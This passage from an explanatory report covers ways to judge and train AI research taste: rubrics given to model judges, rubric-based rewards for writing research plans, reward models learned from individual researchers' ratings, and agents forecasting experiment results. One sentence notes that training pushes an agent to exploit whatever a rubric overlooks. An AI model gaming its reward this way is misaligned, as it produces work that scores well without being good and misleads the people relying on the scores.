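Developers can try to make such judgements more reliable by giving the judge a rubric, whose cost depends mainly on the expert who writes it. In *TASTE*, the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60% and that of four other models by between 1 and 15 points. Adding examples of the researchers' choices helped some models and hurt others, partly because the models picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

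A rubric is harder to use as a reward than as an aid to judging, because training pushes the agent to exploit whatever the rubric overlooks. Even so, Shashwat Goel, Rishi Hazra and colleagues had some success using rubrics to train a language model to write research plans, as they report in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They had a model extract a rubric for each research goal from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the original model then graded the plans. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of the goals, and they approved 84% of the rubrics.

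The experts judged the plans without anyone carrying them out, so the result shows that a rubric can teach a model to write plans that experts like, but not whether those plans lead to better research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A rubric that gives many points for clear writing would therefore hide the proposals' main weakness.

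Another option is to skip the rubric and learn a score from a particular person's choices. *TIGER* (2026) did this for research ideas. It trained separate reward models on ratings by two doctoral researchers and by three language models, then checked how often each reward model ranked pairs of ideas the way the two researchers did:

| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
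|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku | 54% | 46% |

Ratings from the other researcher worked almost as well as a researcher's own, while ratings from language models worked much worse. So a language model, even if it is cheap and consistent, may be a poor substitute for the person whose taste the reward is meant to capture. But there were only two researchers, so the close match between them could be a coincidence. These percentages also aren't comparable with those in *TASTE*, because it should be easier to predict the choices of someone whose ratings are in the training data than those of a stranger.

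Research ideas can eventually be checked by running the experiment. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to propose small experiments based on recent papers, forecast the results and then compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, so the agents had some useful judgement. But the reading and searching they did beforehand didn't measurably improve the forecasts. There was also no evidence that the experiment an agent finally chose was better than the first one it wrote down.
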